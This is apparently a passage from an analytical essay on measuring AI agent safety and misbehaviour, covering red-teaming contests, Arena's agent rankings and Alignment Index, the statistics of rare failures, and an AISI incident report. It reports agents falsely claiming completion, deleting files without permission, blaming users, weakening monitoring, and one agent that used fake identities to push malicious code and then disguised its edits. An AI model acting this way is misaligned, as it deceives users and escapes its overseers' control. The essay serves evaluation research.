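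Keeping the attacks private also makes the benchmark harder to check. Outsiders can run their own attacks with the software or ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full set, but they can't see whether the attacks are varied or the grading is sound. Gray Swan also sells testing to several of the developers it compares, so it has a similar conflict of interest to the company Arena.

One purpose of the contests is to give developers attacks to train their models on, but this training makes later scores ambiguous. A model may have learned to distrust instructions in emails and web pages generally, or only to recognise familiar wording, as KataGo learned to handle particular rings. Zorz reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, so more training data doesn't guarantee a better defence. New contests can help show whether a model resists attacks generally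 or has only memorised old ones, if participants bring new ideas and developers haven't seen the attacks.

### Hazards that can't be opened to the public

Anyone who won a contest to extract instructions for a biological weapon would then have those instructions, so public contests use substitutes such as patient records and insulin prices in simulated environments. Fredrikson says the public site offers only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan tests some models without safeguards in private arenas, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

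Holding a contest privately reduces the danger but also loses much of the value of a public one, because fewer people take part and outsiders may never learn how hard they tried or what they found. Results from public contests can't make up for this, because the safeguards they test are partly different. For example, Claude Fable 5 passes sensitive requests about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model. An attempt to obtain patient records would not normally test that defence.

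Shortly after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, someone claimed to have broken its safeguards despite Anthropic's extensive red teaming. Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek. Outsiders have trouble settling such a dispute without an agreed definition of a violation and a grader who can examine the evidence. Publishing that evidence could be dangerous.

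## Misconduct observed in ordinary agent use

Most people who use an agent want it to finish a job, unlike participants in red-teaming contests, who want it to fail. An agent can still do harm in ordinary work, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to touch or by reporting that it tested a program when it didn't. Since June 2026 the company Arena has run Agent Arena, which ranks agents by what happens when visitors to its site give them real tasks.

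### What Agent Arena records

A visitor describes a job and may upload files. The site picks a model at random to do the work with tools such as web search and a command line. Each session has only one agent, so the visitor has no second answer to compare, and the site doesn't reveal the model's name even afterwards.

Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week before the launch. Writing code made up 17.5% of them, research 10.8% and debugging 8.9%. One visitor spent 162 turns repairing the autopilot of a simulated underwater vehicle. In 45% of opening messages, visitors handed over a whole piece of work, and in another 14% they let the agent run on its own.

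The first ranking combined five signals from these sessions:

- confirmed success, meaning that the visitor's last click on a task's approve and disapprove buttons was an approval;
- praise versus complaint, which compares the number of explicitly pleased and displeased messages;
- steerability, or whether the visitor accepted the agent's fix after correcting it;
- bash recovery, the number of further commands the agent needed after its own mistake caused an error on the command line (bash), with a penalty for giving up;
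- tool hallucination, which means that the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

### Why random assignment matters

If visitors chose their own agents, programmers might take their hardest bugs to the model with the best reputation, which could then fail more often than a weaker model given easier jobs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, warns that this problem makes its results unreliable for comparing models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Under random assignment, every model gets the same mix of jobs and visitors on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the model.

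Let Y be the result of a session on one signal, for example 1 for an approval and 0 for a disapproval. Let Y(t) be the result the same session would have had with model t. The effect of model t is

τ(t) = E[Y(t) − Y]

where E is the average over all sessions if every model is equally likely to be picked. Nobody can observe Y(t) for a session that went to another model. But the sessions that did go to t are a random sample, so their average can stand in for the missing results:

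τ(t) = E[Y | model t] − E[Y]

The site may in fact pick some models more often than others, so Arena weights the sessions:

estimated τ(t) = (Σ w_i Y_i ÷ Σ w_i, over sessions with t) − (Σ w_i Y_i ÷ Σ w_i, over all sessions)

w_i = q / p_i

Here p_i is the probability that the site would pick the model it used in session i, and q is what that probability would be if all models were equally likely. Suppose model A handles 800 of 1,000 sessions and succeeds in 60% of them, while model B handles 200 and succeeds in 70%. Each of A's sessions gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each of B's gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, so both models carry a total weight of 500. The weighted average is 65%, and the effects are −5 points for A and +5 for B. Without weights, the average would be 62%, and it would change whenever the site changed how often it picked each model.

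Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, calculates each signal separately and averages the results. In the first ranking, GPT-5.5 on its high setting led with +10.7%, and Grok 4.3 came last with −25.1%.

### Where the causal reading is weaker

Random assignment makes the agents' full sets of sessions comparable, but some signals seem to use only part of each set. Steerability depends on sessions in which the visitor corrected the agent, and how often that happens depends on the agent. Suppose two agents receive the same 100 tasks, ten of them hard. The better agent makes mistakes only on the ten hard tasks and fixes five of them when corrected. The weaker agent makes mistakes on the same ten and on 30 easy ones, and fixes three of the hard ones and 27 of the easy ones. The weaker agent's steerability is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and the better agent's is 50%, even though the better agent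 did better on both kinds of task.

Clicks on the approve button have a similar weakness, because not every visitor clicks. An agent can also earn a click by falsely claiming success, if the visitor believes it.

Arena explains on its help page that it may switch to another model when a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. If such a session still counts for the first model, its score leaves out some of its worst behaviour.

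### The revision of November 2026

On 18 November Arena revised the signals and renamed the ranking the Agent Arena Index.

| Signal in June | Signal after 18 November |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Task Completion |
| Praise versus complaint | Praise vs Complaint |
| Steerability | Steerability, judged by the agent's very next response |
| Bash recovery | Bash Reliability |
| Tool hallucination | none |

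The four remaining signals have equal weight. Arena's help page describes Bash Reliability both as how often the agent causes an error and as how quickly it recovers from one. An agent that rarely causes errors but recovers from them slowly would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

The scale has also changed. In August, Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a net improvement of +12.19%. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), the part of the ranking that covers coding, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 1,487, 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. These scores don't come from battles, so although they look like Elo ratings, a 107-point lead does not mean that Fable would win 65% of comparisons. On Task Completion alone, Fable led Opus by only four points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was ahead of both.

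### The Alignment Index

A model that pleases visitors and finishes tasks may still mislead people or exceed its instructions. Arena saw signs of this in June, finding that agents silently dropped one part of a multi-part request 8% of the time. On 8 October it introduced the Arena Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Arena (2026) announced the index together with its $200 million funding round, and some of the developers whose models it ranks are also its customers.

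The Index counts three kinds of failure. An unauthorised action, such as deleting files without permission, goes beyond what the user requested or permitted. False attribution means ascribing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, as when an agent says it removed a safety check "as you asked" but the user hadn't asked for that. Deceptive completion means claiming that a task is complete when it isn't. An AI judge grades the sessions, with human review.

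Agents falsely claimed to have completed their work in about 10% of sessions on average and in 48% of code-debugging sessions. If debugging made up about 9% of sessions, as it did of tasks in June, it would account for roughly two-fifths of the false claims. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what visitors ask for.

Arena lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and reports that alignment has improved from one model generation to the next. Several OpenAI models were near the top, with Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 had lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. This doesn't contradict their high scores, because the Index measures failures towards the user and has no category for lying to others on the user's behalf.

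### Honesty or competence?

An agent can falsely claim success only if it has failed. The rate of false claims is therefore a product:

rate of false claims = share of tasks failed × share of failures the agent presents as successes

Suppose one agent fails 10% of its tasks and conceals 60% of those failures, while another fails 30% and conceals 20%. Both make false claims in 6% of sessions, but the second is much more honest about its failures. If the first became better at coding and failed only 5% of its tasks, but still concealed 60% of its failures, its rate of false claims would fall to 3% and it would rise in the ranking without becoming more honest.

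*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tests 24 models in 904 scenarios, raises the related concern that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. The improvement Arena found across generations could come partly from greater capability. Users benefit from fewer false claims whatever the reason, but the share of failures an agent conceals is more useful for predicting what it will do on a task too hard for it. Arena could estimate that share from the same sessions.

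### Do models behave differently in tests?

Models in staged tests often notice that something is artificial, as the agents running vending machines did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in simulated workplaces. Some runs showed signs that the model suspected a test. Such a model may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

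Arena argues that fixed benchmarks stop working once models detect that they are being tested. Its own sessions have an advantage here because visitors bring real problems, such as a bug they want fixed, rather than invented dilemmas. Visitors also give muddled instructions and change their minds in ways a test designer might not think of.

The sessions still take place on a site that exists to evaluate models. They all use Arena's tools and probably similar standing instructions, which a model could learn to recognise if its developer trained it on records from the site. A developer could also tune a model to behave carefully there without intending to deceive anyone. Nobody has shown that either happens. Researchers could check by comparing a model's conduct on Arena with its conduct in similar sessions on its developer's own service.

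### How far to trust the judge

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also used AI judges on real sessions, but found far lower rates than Arena. It defines overselling as overconfident, misleading or false statements, including declaring incomplete tasks done. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset, compared with Arena's 48% for debugging. It also found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions. The studies covered different models and tasks, but much of the gap probably comes from their different thresholds, since the 1.8% figure counts only severe cases.

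The judge's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent takes unauthorised actions in 1% of sessions, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the other sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 99, so more than half of its flags are false. A second agent with half the true rate would get about 145 flags against the first agent's 189, so the first would appear only 1.3 times as bad.

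People who review the flagged sessions can remove false accusations, but they can find cases the AI judge missed only if they also read a sample of the sessions it passed. The judge is especially likely to miss a case when an agent describes its unfinished work convincingly, because the description may fool both the user and the judge. The judge may also favour models related to it, as AI judges of ordinary answers do.

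These problems are manageable for common failures. With about 3,300 sessions per model and a failure rate of 10%, the standard error is roughly half a percentage point, so a two-point gap between models is unlikely to be due to chance. Errors that affect all models alike won't change their order.

### What zero cases can show

Rare failures are a different matter, even with a perfect judge. The calculation that gave a limit of 0.05% for June's unbroken red-teaming challenge applies here too. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of n clean sessions is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

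p ≈ 3/n

The Index contains 90,000 sessions from 27 models, an average of about 3,300 per model. A model with no cases of some grave failure in 3,300 sessions could still have a true failure rate of about 1 in 1,100, which would produce around 900 cases in a million sessions. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would require three million sessions without a failure for a single model, 33 times as many as the Index contains for all 27.

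If the judge catches only 60% of cases, 3,300 sessions are worth about 2,000, and the limit rises to about 1 in 670.

A bigger problem is that most tasks, such as building a film list, give an agent little opportunity to do anything terrible. Suppose only one session in 100 gives an agent a tempting opportunity to do something grave, such as bypassing an access control that blocks its work. Then 3,300 clean sessions include only 33 with such an opportunity, and the agent might still take nearly one in eleven of them. Its clean record would offer little protection in a job where these opportunities arise every day.

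Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, about one in 47,000, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. At that rate, the chance of seeing no incidents would be 93% in 3,300 sessions and about 15% in all 90,000. Anthropic (2026) later discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Cybersecurity tests also provide far more opportunity for this kind of misconduct than ordinary use does.

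Another way to find rare events is to collect complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many sessions produced them. But they suggest that serious failures occur in ordinary use, and they could help Arena decide what to look for.

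### Tests that supply the opportunity

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a difficult cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

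In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to succeeding.

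Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The other two came from one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are unreliable because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of one continuous effort.

AISI was comparing two versions of a test of hacking ability, not trying to provoke misconduct, and discovered the misconduct when its security staff noticed unusual network traffic. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted limits. The mistake doesn't explain all of the misconduct, since agents also overstepped when they had what they needed. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

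The 122 runs revealed conduct that might never appear in thousands of ordinary sessions, because the task was hard and the means to cheat were available. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes staged tests in general as "stress tests, not ordinary interactions". The 8% of runs with unsanctioned actions is not an estimate of how often agents take such actions for ordinary users.

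A more tightly controlled experiment can also show what makes misconduct more likely. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) turned 159 American court cases into situations where a model could mislead someone about an important fact, though nobody told it to. Without added pressure, the 20 models committed or supported fraud 3.0% of the time when advising a user, 14.7% when drafting a message and 21.4% when acting directly. The facts of the cases were the same, so the increase comes from the model's role. This would be hard to see in records of ordinary use, because people give agents different jobs from the ones they ask advice about.

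### Combining real requests with controlled runs

On 3 December 2026, Arena published its first agent safety ranking. It picked 735 dangerous requests concerning cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and had other models grade the results.

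The selected requests amount to about one conversation in 245, so a model with 3,300 ordinary sessions might receive only 13 or 14 of them. In the new test, every model received all 735. The models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Given five tries at each request, MiniMax complied at least once with 68.3% of them. The figure would have been about 95% if the tries had been independent, but the successes clustered, as they had in the red-teaming contests.

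Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. In 29.5% of cases, the model began to act before refusing, which a test of only the final answer would not have detected.

This ranking measures obedience to harmful requests, whereas the Alignment Index measures misconduct that nobody requested, but the same design would work for both. Arena could collect the rare sessions in which an agent had an opportunity to overstep and replay them with every model. The drawbacks are that no real user answers the agent's questions and that a model may notice the missing internet connection and suspect a test.

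### Models that never enter

In its reply to the 2025 audit, Arena said that it publishes results only for publicly available models. The December ranking also left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, though Arena plans to test them in the same way.

A developer may use a new model internally, with broad access to the developer's systems, before the public can try it. AISI says that harm may come from capable agents in internal research as well as from misuse of public ones. The configurations in AISI's own incident, which had filters switched off, were not on sale either. Readers can't learn about the risks of such systems from a ranking of public models, and a good score for the public version doesn't apply to the same model with fewer safeguards.

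### An order is not a threshold

A ranking can tell someone which of two agents misbehaves less, but not whether either one misbehaves rarely enough to use.

Suppose a company expects a million sessions a year and could tolerate ten serious unauthorised actions, so its threshold is one in 100,000. If three agents have true rates of one in 1,000, one in 2,000 and one in 5,000, the third is the best, but the company should use none of them. If the rates are instead one in 200,000, one in 500,000 and one in a million, the order is the same, but all three qualify, even the worst.

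The company also needs evidence that the rate is below the threshold, which by the 3/n rule takes 300,000 relevant sessions without a case, about 90 times the average for a model in the Alignment Index. If the company lets the agent delete files only after a person approves, it can accept a higher rate of attempts and needs less evidence. The right threshold therefore depends on each user's job and safeguards.

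Scores on the Agent Arena Index can't serve as a threshold because they are relative to the average model. Arena explains that a model's score falls when a strong competitor joins, even if the model's own behaviour hasn't changed. The Alignment Index is more useful here because it starts from failures that Arena can count. A safety decision would need those counts for each model and type of failure, separated by severity, with an upper limit on the failure rate wherever the count is zero.
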